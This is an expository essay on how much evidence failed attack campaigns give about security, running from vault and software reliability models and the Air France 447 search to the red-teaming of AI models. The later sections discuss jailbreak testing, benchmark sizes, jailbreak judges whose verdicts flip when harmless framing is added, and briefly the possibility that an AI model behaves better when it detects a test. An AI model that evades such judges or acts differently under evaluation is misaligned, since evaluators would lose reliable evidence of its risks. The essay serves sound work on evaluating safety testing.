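In the simplest model the hazard is a constant, λ, and R(e) = e^(−λe), so the hundredth hour of attack is as dangerous as the first. Reliability engineers often have good reason to use this model, because the next input to a program is about as likely to cause a malfunction as the last one. Littlewood and colleagues saw two reasons why attacks would not fit it, one suggesting that the hazard would rise as an attack continues and the other that it would fall.

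An attacker normally starts with whatever seems most likely to work for the least effort. Suppose a burglar has four ideas, each of which takes ten hours to try, with chances of success of 40%, 20%, 5% and 1%. The hazard falls with each attempt, and if the vault is still shut after thirty hours, this burglar has only a 1% chance left. The fall looks less steep to the owner, because the burglar may not try the ideas in the order the owner would have chosen, and several burglars working together will have different favourites. If many attackers come one after another and each gives up quickly, the owner may see a roughly constant hazard, since each new attacker starts with the idea they think most promising.

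Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who learns something useful from each failure becomes more dangerous with every hour, and the digit-by-digit keypad is an extreme example. The two tendencies might roughly cancel out, which would make the constant-hazard model a reasonable approximation. Littlewood and colleagues said they did not know whether they do, and that only data could settle it.

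The owner's uncertainty can also make the hazard appear to fall. Even if λ is constant, an owner who does not know its value will lower their estimate as the vault survives. The lower estimate reflects a change in the owner's beliefs, and the burglar may be as close to getting in as before.

It is also possible that R(e) never reaches zero. If no attack exists within the threat model, unlimited effort will not produce one, so anyone who thinks this possible should expect the curve to level off. Take a buyer who starts at 4 to 1 that the vault is breakable, and who believes that a breakable vault has a constant hazard of one break per 100 hours:

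R(e) = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−e/100)

After 100 hours without a break, this buyer's probability that the vault is unbreakable rises from 20% to 40%, and after 500 hours it reaches 97%. The 97% figure depends on a constant hazard. If the only way in requires 1,000 hours of study before it has any chance of working, 500 hours of failure are no evidence that it doesn't exist. The record so far can't show whether the curve has levelled off for good or is about to drop.

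### A thousand small attacks or one large one

A maker might advertise that its vault has withstood 10,000 hours of attack, adding up the hours of everyone who has tried. Littlewood and colleagues wrote down the model that would justify this. If *n* attackers are independent and equally capable, succeed purely at random, and spend efforts *e₁* to *eₙ*, the chance that the system survives them all is

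exp(−λΣeᵢ)

This formula depends only on the total Σeᵢ, so 10,000 burglars who spend an hour each are equivalent to one who spends 10,000 hours. They called the model "very naïve" and asked whether the equivalence was reasonable.

The number of failed attempts can be a poor measure of security against an attacker who learns from them. Suppose a keypad with a six-digit code shows whether each digit is right and allows another try at a wrong one. One burglar with 60 presses is certain to get in. If ten burglars who don't talk to each other get six presses each, and the keypad resets whenever one leaves, each must get every digit right the first time. The chance that any of them gets in is about 1 in 100,000. Similarly, a manager who has turned down a thousand bribes of $50 may still accept one of $50,000.

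Splitting up the effort can also help the attackers, because someone in a crowd may have the right idea when a lone burglar has run out. A crowd helps less if its members think alike. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether attackers who cooperate and deliberately take different approaches might do even better than independent ones, based on earlier work about program versions that teams make different on purpose. They also suggested asking which division of a given total effort an owner should fear most.

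A total of 10,000 hours is therefore hard to interpret without a breakdown by campaign. When attackers learn as they go, the length of the longest campaign may be more informative than the total.

### Students against a working network

Littlewood and colleagues proposed settling some of these questions by having "tame" attackers attack a real system. Two of the proposers tried this with researchers at Chalmers University of Technology. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, which the researchers believed was the first experiment of its kind.

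The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations with a shared file server, which other people kept using during the attacks. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts. They had physical access to the workstations but not the server. They had to work alone and report their hours, methods and gains. Of the 22 students who came to the briefing, 13 took part. Over seven weeks they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

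About two thirds of the students' methods were standard ones they seem to have known already. All nine students who used one well-known trick to take over a workstation succeeded, and seven of them went on to take over the server. The researchers had picked a modestly protected system because they worried that otherwise nobody would get in.

Olovsson and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether such experiments were feasible and how to run them. An important part of this was measuring effort, which proved difficult. Some students left software running on many machines at once, and the researchers had no way to convert computer time into working hours. Others used free tools that had taken somebody else a long time to write. A few set traps that did nothing until another user triggered them. Many students left out the time they spent thinking and planning, or filled in their forms long afterwards.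 One student had to look up the most common trick in the manuals and took far longer than most of the others who used it. The researchers could list the components of effort but did not manage to combine them into one number.

Nearly all the students also stopped after one or two breaches, and some lost interest because breaking in had been too easy. Hardly anyone attempted a method that was new to them. The experiment therefore produced little data on attackers who keep going after using up the familiar methods, which is the situation in which a clean record arises.

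The experiment did show how much an owner can miss. The system's administrator restored a main password that one student had changed, and shut the system down a few times when it was overloaded, but otherwise he noticed almost nothing. If that student had left the password alone, the administrator might have reported seven weeks without a break-in.

The Chalmers group ran further experiments, including one on a network of personal computers that Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) described in *On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion*. From these data they developed a hypothesis about how attacks unfold, which Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) set out in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*. It has three phases:

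- In the *learning phase*, attackers are getting to know the system. They rarely succeed, and when they do it is mostly luck.
- In the *standard attack phase*, they work through known methods and succeed much more often.
- In the *innovative attack phase*, they have run out of known methods and must invent their own. Their chance of success drops again.

On this account the hazard is low, then high, then low again. The exponential pattern that the Chalmers researchers reported at the 1996 meeting came from the standard phase, so the hazard seemed constant in that phase. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, suggested that traditional reliability methods might apply to attacks.

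The constant hazard is a real result, but it appeared while students were successfully using known methods on a poorly protected network. That part of an attack matters least for a system nobody has broken. If the system's maker has already blocked those methods, a competent attacker will soon reach the innovative phase, on which the experiments provide little evidence. According to a Chalmers doctoral thesis, *Practical Experimentation as a Tool for Vulnerability Analysis and Security Evaluation* (1995), most of the students' effort fell in the standard phase. The same thesis describes how a skilled team found many problems in a pre-release database system that its developers believed to be very secure.

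The phases also affect how to interpret a failed campaign. If the attackers were still in the learning phase when they gave up, their failure is weak evidence that the system is secure. If they had worked carefully through every standard method, their failure is good evidence that those methods don't work, but much weaker evidence about other methods.

Later researchers used the Chalmers figures because they had little other data. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues needed an average time for an attacker who already has a suitable tool. At Chalmers, a pair of students had needed about four hours per breach, but McQueen and colleagues could not tell whether this meant four hours in total or four hours each, so they chose eight hours, "somewhat arbitrarily". In *Modeling system integrity of a security critical system using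 Colored Petri Nets* (2005), Houmb and Sallhammar used the learning and standard phases as delays in a simulation, but gave the innovative phase no delay of its own.

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of work from 1981 to 2008, found that the validity of most methods of quantifying security was still "strikingly unclear". Researchers had taken many of their assumptions from other fields without good evidence that these held for security. The approach is still used. In *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2022) updated the time-to-compromise measure for the systems that run power stations and waterworks.

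### Yesterday's attackers

An individual attacker learns during a campaign, and attackers as a group improve from year to year as they get better tools, read about each other's work and train their successors. A record of failed attacks reflects the abilities those attackers had at the time.

Suppose burglars have spent 1,000 hours a year for ten years trying and failing to open a vault. If their skill never changed, the vault has withstood 10,000 hours of attack at their current level. But if they achieve twice as much per hour each year, last year's work counts for only 500 of this year's hours, the year before's for 250, and so on. The whole decade then adds up to just under 2,000 hours. Next year's 1,000 hours will be worth 2,000 of this year's, slightly more than the previous ten years combined.

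Littlewood and Strigini's formula, t₀/(t₀ + t), shows how this changes a forecast if effort takes the place of time. The vault has a 91% chance of surviving another year (10,000/11,000) if the burglars never improve, but about a 50% chance if they double their productivity every year. A longer history would hardly help, since even a century of such attacks would equal only about 2,000 hours of work at this year's productivity.

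This calculation is still generous, because it assumes that better attackers are only faster, when some can also do things that others cannot. McQueen and colleagues had an expert judge which flaws in a sample of 20 known software flaws attackers of different skill levels could exploit. A novice could use 3, a beginner 6, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert all 20. If a system had three flaws picked at random from that list, the chance of being unable to use any of them would be 60% for a novice, 7% for an intermediate attacker and zero for an expert. Novices may never come close to a flaw that an expert could use, however many hours they spend trying to break such a system.

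The expert based these judgements largely on whether usable attack code was already available. A flaw counted as expert-only if there was no ready code or the code needed major changes. When somebody publishes a simple tool for such a flaw, novices can exploit it, although neither they nor the system has changed. AI tools that find flaws in old, much-examined software likewise give people abilities they did not have before.

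McQueen and colleagues' model also shows how quickly a clean record might stop being good evidence of security, even when a system has no known flaws. They assumed that somebody discovers a new flaw in a component about every 30 days and that a working attack follows about six days later. Under these assumptions, an expert would need 21 days on average to get in, and a novice would need 193. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are rough guesses, but they imply that a month without a break-in is much stronger evidence of security if the attacker was an expert than if the attacker was a novice.

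Attackers also choose where to use their improved abilities. McQueen and colleagues applied the model to an industrial control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86% of the known flaws overall, but only 42% of those in the component along the attacker's best route. The estimated time to break into that component rose by 13% to 30%. Defenders would have learned little about that route from failed attacks on the well-defended components.

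The owner can't tell from a log with no successful attacks how quickly it is going out of date, because it looks the same whether attackers are improving quickly or not at all. The owner has to judge their progress from other evidence, such as their results against similar systems. The owner can also update the record by inviting today's best attackers to try the unchanged vault. If they fail, 100 hours of their attempts may be stronger evidence of its security than thousands of hours from a decade ago.

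## How much evidence does one failed campaign carry?

Failure by today's best attackers is strong evidence of security because they would probably have found a break if there was one. A campaign's *detection power*, *d*, is the probability that it would have found a break if one existed within the threat model. Once a buyer has a figure for *d*, the number of attempts in the campaign no longer matters.

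### Updating on a failed search

The calculation comes from the theory of searching for lost objects, which has helped navies find sunken submarines. When a ship scans a patch of sea and finds nothing, the wreck is less likely to be there. The better the equipment is at detecting wrecks, the more that likelihood falls.

Let *p* be the probability, before the campaign, that the vault is breakable. The campaign can fail because the vault is breakable and the attackers missed the break, which has probability p(1 − d), or because the vault is unbreakable, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The probability that the vault is breakable, given that the campaign failed, is therefore

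p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the vault is breakable by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that the campaign would break a breakable vault. The buyer who expected a breakable vault to survive the brochure's attacks half the time was assuming that *d* was 0.5.

Suppose a buyer starts at *p* = 0.5 and hires a team with a detection power of 0.8. If the team fails, *p* falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If a second, independent team with the same detection power also fails, *p* falls to about 0.04.

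### Teams that miss the same things

*p* falls to 0.04 only if the second team has an 80% chance of finding a break that the first team missed. If both teams trained on the same course and neither knows how to attack hinges, that chance may be close to zero. If their blind spots are identical, the second team was certain to fail once the first had, so *p* stays at 0.17.

Most pairs of teams fall somewhere in between. The table starts from *p* = 0.5 and assumes every team has a detection power of 0.8. In the middle column, there is a 10% chance that no team's methods can break a breakable vault, and the teams are otherwise independent.

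| Failed campaigns | Independent teams | 10% of possible breaks beyond every team | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9% | 17% |
| Any number | approaches 0% | never below 9% | 17% |

The values in the middle column have a floor. If a share *u* of possible breaks lies beyond every method in use, the combined detection power cannot exceed 1 − *u*, however many people join in. With *u* = 30% and a starting *p* of 0.5, the floor is 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. More hours of the same work cannot lower it, but a new method might. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for automated security testing, where a system that looks for only some kinds of weakness can find at most the share of weaknesses of those kinds.

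Teams' failures can also be correlated when the teams share no habits, because some breaks are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a breakable vault is equally likely to have an easy break, which any team finds 95% of the time, or a hard one, which any team finds 20% of the time. The first team's detection power is 58%. If it fails, any break that exists is probably a hard one, so the second team's detection power is only 24%, although it is just as skilled.

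### The silent beacons

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues used those failures to map where it might be (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). They represented the possible positions by 75,000 points and reduced each point's weight according to the chance that earlier searches would have detected a wreck there. They applied the same update to each point that we applied to the vault.

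In one of the failed searches, two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues gave the sensors a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons always survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. Stone and colleagues used a weighted average of the two, 77%.

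The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Both beacons had probably failed in the crash, so the listening search had almost no chance of detecting the wreck. Stone and colleagues had suspected this and drawn a second map that assumed both beacons had failed. That map gave the wreck's true position a high probability. The 2011 search found the wreck after a week. Welsh (2014) remarked in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that searchers who had ruled the area out as already searched would never have found it.

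The team had been more cautious about the search from the air. Planes and ships had seen no debris for almost six days. This seemed so unlikely that the team allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, which capped its detection power at 30%. A buyer can likewise allow for the chance that a security team may have had the wrong tools or a misconfigured copy of the vault.

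Averaging in this way works for one campaign but can go wrong for two. Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have tracked the beacons' condition and the wreck's position jointly. Suppose a vault has a 50% chance of being breakable, and a team's tools have a 50% chance of being useless against this model of vault. If the tools work, *d* is 0.9. The average detection power is then 45%, and one failure lowers *p* from 50% to 35%. That failure also raises the probability that the tools are useless from 50% to 65%, so a second failure with the same tools lowers *p* only to 34%. A buyer who used the 45% figure twice would get 23%.

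### Bits of evidence

So far, an unbreakable vault never opens for a burglar. Testers of AI models rarely have such a clean alternative, since even a model that they would accept may occasionally give a harmful answer. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, allowed for this in July 2026 by comparing two hypotheses, that a model poses elevated risk and that its risk is acceptable. Each has its own elicitation rate:

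- *q₁* is the probability that the testing procedure elicits harm if the risk is elevated.
- *q₀* is the probability that it elicits harm if the risk is acceptable.

A trial that elicits no harm multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur expresses its evidence in bits:

|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Each bit of evidence from a clean trial halves the odds that the system is vulnerable. If *q₀* is zero, *q₁* is equivalent to the detection power *d*, and a failed campaign with *d* = 0.8 provides 2.3 bits.

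Kaur compares a static benchmark, a fixed list of 520 harmful requests, with adaptive campaigns. The last column below adds how each clean result would change a 50% probability of elevated risk.

| Procedure, with no harm found | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence | Probability of elevated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.1% each | 0.05% each | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| One discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
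| Five undiscriminating campaigns | 90% each | 85% each | 2.92 bits | 12% |

Kaur chose all these rates to illustrate how the formula behaves, and they don't describe any published procedure. With these rates, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one discriminating campaign. Part of the gap comes from assuming that the acceptable model is half as harmful as the risky one. But even if the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 520 clean prompts would carry only 0.75 bits.

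A high attack success rate is a poor measure of how well an attack tests safety. If an attack elicits harm from nearly every model, safe or unsafe, its failure against one model is weak evidence that the model is safe. If it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence either way.

Kaur counts an entire adaptive attack campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each based on the previous answers. To run an independent second trial, testers must start again with a different operator or random seed and share nothing with the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting prompts instead of campaigns.

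But starting again doesn't remove shared blind spots. Kaur credits five discriminating campaigns with 15.85 bits of evidence. If 5% of risky models hide their harmful behaviour from every method the testers use, all five campaigns will miss it in at least 5% of risky models. For an acceptable model, all five would find nothing 59% of the time. Five failed campaigns then provide at most 3.6 bits, little more than one campaign does.

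### How many prompts are enough?

Kaur also calculates how long a list of prompts must be before a clean result means much. Let *h* be the harm rate of a risky model, *rh* the lower rate of an acceptable one, and *τ* the factor by which the tester wants to multiply the odds of elevated risk. For small *h*, the number of prompts needed is about

n ≈ −ln τ / (h(1 − r))

If a risky model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model does so half as often, 138 prompts without a harmful answer halve the odds that the tested model is risky, and 458 cut the odds to a tenth of their starting value. If the risky rate is 1 in 10,000, the same reductions take 13,862 and 46,049 prompts. A tester limited to 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds when the risky rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur claims that longer lists are the wrong remedy for harms this rare, but does not claim that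 any particular kind of harm is.

The factor *τ* should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs to cut the odds to a hundredth. That takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

One of Kaur's results supports benchmarks less than it seems to. If a risky model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers provides 3.8 bits of evidence, and a run with one provides 2.8 bits. Under Kaur's formula, both runs favour the acceptable model, because a risky model would be expected to give about five harmful answers.

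Kaur then applied the arithmetic to eight widely used test suites, using their real sizes but assuming the same harm rates for each. The chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate had dropped from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Ruling out a 1% rate takes fewer prompts, and seven of the suites have enough, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate would give no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time.

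The audit describes what lists of these lengths could establish under favourable conditions. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the suites differ in much more than length. Kaur also measured the wording of AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, and found their prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary users' messages. That comparison used no real attack traffic, because Kaur knew of no large public collection, so how far the suites are from what attackers send remains unknown.

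Published results often lack the numbers needed for such a calculation. In 2023 Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from Claude 2 that judges rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report did not include the number of harmful responses out of the 1,640 sampled, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and calls the assumed harm rates "defensible rather than authoritative". Estimating *q₀* is especially hard because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. A tester can put an upper limit on *q₀* instead, but this understates the evidence. The limits on benchmarks assume roughly independent trials, and Kaur regards the performance of adaptive attacks on very rare harms as the most important open question. It is also unclear how to combine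 evidence from different kinds of test.

### Measuring detection power

Testers can estimate their detection power by attacking a *positive control*, a system known to be breakable, in the same way. The searchers for Flight 447 had a positive control for their sonar, which picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, but none for the beacons. Kaur wants AI laboratories to use a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

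A small set of control vaults leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a team opens 8 of 10 breakable vaults, the exact 95% interval for its detection power runs from 44% to 97%. If a buyer starts with a 50% probability that the real vault can be opened, the team's failure to open it could lower that probability to anywhere from about 36% to 2%. The control vaults may also be unrepresentative, because somebody has already found their flaws, and those are probably easier to find than undiscovered ones. Attackers may also try harder when they know that a vault can be opened. An AI model may behave better when it detects a test, in which case the team's success rate on a reference model that doesn't do this will be too high.

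Planting a flaw in the system under test avoids some of these differences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) did this for image classifiers. Researchers attack these classifiers with *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person hardly notices but the classifier mislabels them. When an attack finds none, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak.

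To tell these apart, Zimmermann and colleagues kept most of a defended program and replaced its last layer with a simple two-way classifier. They trained the classifier to give the original picture one label and certain slightly altered copies the other. This guaranteed that at least one successful attack existed within the permitted amount of alteration. Then they ran the attack that the defence's inventors had used. The attack passed the test if it succeeded on at least 95% of the pictures.

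The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed a test of whether they could reliably find flaws planted in modified versions of those defences. One attack found the planted flaw only 4% of the time. After researchers fixed a mistake in its code and let it run for longer, it found the flaw every time. It also cut the real defence's accuracy under attack from the reported 60% to at most 1%. Another defence relied on a detector for suspicious pictures, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that took the detector into account reduced that defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

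Two poor evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly but the evaluators had aimed it at the wrong label, which the planted flaws could not reveal. In the other, the planted flaws were so easy to find that random guessing found more than 75% of them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with flaws that are very hard to find, making them easier until the attack finds nearly all of them, and checking that random guessing finds far fewer. Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defences. Since all 13 defences were breakable, the study can't show how well the test would work on a sound defence.

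Planting flaws that are too easy to find is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a weak campaign look like strong evidence. Suppose a team finds 90% of the flaws that a vault's maker has planted, but would find only 20% of the flaws that the maker overlooked. If a buyer starts with *p* at 50% and assumes the 90% rate applies to overlooked flaws too, they will lower *p* to 9% when the team finds nothing else, but the correct figure is 44%. A gap like this is likely, since the maker can plant only flaws that someone has thought of, and has presumably removed the real flaws that were easy to notice.

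The overlap between two teams' findings gives another estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a program, another finds 15, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15 flaws, which suggests a detection power of 80% per flaw. If the teams are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the program has about 20 × 15/12 = 25 flaws. The teams have found 23 of them, leaving about two.

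But if the program also has 30 flaws that neither team could ever find, the overlap would look the same. Shared blind spots increase the overlap, as does having some flaws that are easier to find than others, so the teams seem more thorough than they are. Dividing the work reduces the overlap and has the opposite effect. The method also needs findings to compare, so teams that found no serious breaks must use minor flaws or results from another system, and either may provide little evidence about serious breaks in this one.

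### When the judge is wrong

A successful attack isn't recorded as one if nobody recognises it. Attackers often try to *jailbreak* AI models, which means getting them to answer requests they should refuse. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so testers use another program as a judge. If a campaign finds a break with probability *d* and the judge recognises it with probability *s*, the effective detection power is *ds*.

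*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on a sample of 400 answers from two models. The judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If a campaign has a 0.8 chance of breaking a vulnerable model but produces only one jailbreak when it succeeds, a judge with the overall miss rate lowers the chance of detecting the vulnerability to 0.61. A buyer who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was vulnerable would then lower that estimate to 28% after a clean report, instead of to 17% with a judge that missed nothing.

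Other judges are much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested several on 596 answers labelled by people. Three general-purpose language models recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, while a classifier trained for the job recognised 97%. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer, without changing the harmful text, reversed the language models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. With such a judge, a campaign could succeed repeatedly and still be recorded as a failure.

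Judges also raise false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers will flag about 12 in a test of 520 prompts, even if every answer is harmless. A report of no successes then depends on someone's decisions about which flags to dismiss. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of labelled answers. The best wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other. On the second set, which left out plain refusals and so contained harder cases, more than a third of the successes that one popular judge reported were false.

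Noumi and colleagues suggest having a second judge check every attack the first one flags as successful. In their modelled example, 5% of attacks succeed, and the first judge correctly flags 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures. Only 14% of the attacks it flags are real successes. A second, independent judge raises that to 57%. Two judges from the same family of models may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little or nothing.

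The second judge makes positive reports more trustworthy but clean reports less so. It recognises only 85% of the successes it sees, so the pair recognises 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, of all successes. Missed successes matter more than false positives when interpreting a failed campaign.

Some successful attacks are counted as failures because the judge never scores them. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, a widely used tool for attacking AI models, records an attempt as failed when it cannot score the answer, for example because the provider blocked it or the connection broke. They expect this to happen more often when an attack is working, because providers block harmful answers. If 30% of real successes are lost this way, a judge that recognises 90% of the successes it scores will catch only 63% of the total. Noumi and colleagues recommend reporting unscored attempts separately.

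### Severe tests

Karl Popper argued that a theory earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed this idea into an account of statistical evidence. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she calls a claim severely tested to the extent that it passes a test that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". For the claim that a vault is unbreakable, the probability that a campaign would have found a flaw, if one existed, is the campaign's detection power.

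Severity depends on the exact claim. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) discusses an example of Mayo's in which engineers take 100 readings of the water discharged from a water plant's cooling system and get an average of 152 °F, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true average is above 150 passes a severe test, because if it were 150 or lower, the engineers would have got a lower average over 97% of the time. The same readings give the claim that it is above 153 a severity of only 16%, so that claim has not passed a severe test. Similarly, a week of guessing at a keypad may severely test the claim that no common code works while hardly testing the claim that there is no way in.

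Mayo also insists that a well-tested claim is different from a probable one. Suppose only 5% of an excellent maker's vaults are breakable. A new vault from that maker is probably secure, even though it is untested. Now suppose a buyer is 95% sure that a cheap vault is breakable, and a team with a detection power of 80% fails to open it. The cheap vault has passed a fairly severe test but is still 79% likely to be breakable. A buyer choosing between the vaults needs those probabilities, while someone auditing the testers mainly needs the detection power. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) connects the two by making the required detection power depend on the prior. For a failed attack to lower the probability that a vault is breakable to 5%, a buyer who starts at 50% needs a detection power of about 95%, and one who starts at 80% needs about 99%.

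Many Bayesians reply that severity should play no part once the data are in, because only the probability of what testers actually observed matters. The disagreement makes little difference for a failed campaign, because the probability of failure against a breakable vault is 1 − d, so severity enters the Bayesian calculation anyway. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers admitted he had not read the book but said that the only hope for concepts like severity was to embed them in a Bayesian framework.

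Van Dongen and colleagues attempted this three years later. They measure the value of a severe test by the expected strength of its evidence, whichever way the test turns out. Starting from even odds, Kaur's discriminating campaign has an expected value of 3.17 bits and the undiscriminating one about 0.15 bits, although both elicit harm from a risky model 90% of the time. A buyer can make this comparison before paying for either campaign.

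*Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of a book by Mayo and Aris Spanos, recounts a more serious objection that Mayo makes to Bayesian testing. A Bayesian who tests a claim must say how probable the data would be if the claim were false, which requires averaging over every rival explanation, including those nobody has thought of. For the vault, this means estimating how likely a team was to find kinds of break that nobody has imagined. The 30% used to calculate the floor of 0.23 is a guess about this.

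Mayo's standard has the same problem, because the chance that a test would have found a flaw also depends on which flaws might be present. Van Dongen and colleagues argue that a test can be severe only relative to particular alternatives. A team can measure how likely its test is to find weaknesses to stolen codes, drilled hinges and bribed managers, but the buyer still needs a separate estimate for everything else.

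## Does software become safer as fewer flaws are found in it?

Software usually has a more detailed security record than an unopened vault. People find flaws in it, the maker fixes them, and after some years new reports become rarer. Engineers call this *reliability growth*. The *discovery curve*, which plots the cumulative number of distinct flaws found against time or effort, climbs steeply at first and then flattens. It can flatten because few flaws are left, but also because people have stopped looking or because many flaws remain that the usual methods rarely find.

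### What testing leaves behind

For ordinary malfunctions, there is a limit to how bad the leftover flaws can be. Bishop and Bloomfield first published this limit in 1996 and explain it in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). It applies to a flaw that makes a program fail λ times per hour of use on average and that somebody fixes the first time it shows.

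1. The chance that the flaw survives *T* hours of use is e^(−λT).
2. A surviving flaw goes on causing λ failures an hour, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is λe^(−λT).
3. This is small if λ is large, because the flaw has almost certainly gone, and small if λ is tiny, because the flaw hardly ever shows. It is greatest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718.
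4. *N* flaws therefore leave an expected failure rate of at most N/(eT).

A program that started with 100 flaws and has had 10,000 hours of use should fail at most 0.0037 times an hour, or once every 272 hours. The table shows what happens if all 100 flaws cause failures at the same rate.

| Each flaw shows once in … | Flaws left after 10,000 hours | Program then fails once in … |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | almost certainly none | 220,000 hours |
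| 10,000 hours | about 37 | 272 hours |
| 100,000 hours | about 90 | 1,100 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | about 99 | 10,100 hours |

In ordinary use, the program with 99 flaws left is far more reliable than the one with 37, so the number of remaining flaws is a poor guide to how often a program fails. The bound also falls slowly, since halving it takes twice as much use.

An estimate of *N*, the number of flaws, can make a forecast much more favourable. If a program began with one flaw, then even at the worst possible failure rate it has a 75% chance of getting through another *T* hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which doesn't use the number of flaws, gives 50% after *T* clean hours. With five flaws, the worst-case chance is 24%. If there was only a 10% chance that the program had any flaws, it is 97.5%. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper *Using a Log-normal Failure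 Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives a less pessimistic bound by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

The original bound assumes that flaws don't overlap, that fixing one leaves the others unchanged, and that nobody adds new ones. It also assumes that people notice every failure and fix its cause immediately. If a flaw causes *d* failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) cites a report that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users reported them. With *d* = 8, the program with 100 flaws could fail every 34 hours.

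For security, the most doubtful assumption is that people will keep using the program in the same way. An attacker who is trying to trigger a flaw may manage it in an afternoon, even if customers trigger it only once in a million hours. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to adjust a reliability bound when real use differs from the tests. But nobody can specify in advance how an inventive attacker will use a program.

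### One flaw against all of them

Even an attacker who searches at random has an advantage over the defender. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

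In Anderson's account, Paddy finds one bug in the first year and Brian finds 100,000, yet there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. Both of Anderson's figures for Brian are ten times too high. Brian's ten million hours of testing would find about 10,000 bugs, which gives him a 1% chance of finding Paddy's.

Having many bugs in the software helps Paddy, the attacker, but not Brian, the defender. With a million bugs, Paddy needs only 1,000 hours to find one. Brian must find the same bug, and his chance of doing so depends on how rare it is, not on how many others he removes. If Windows had only one such bug, Paddy would need a million years on average to find it.

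Anderson considered three ways out for the defender:

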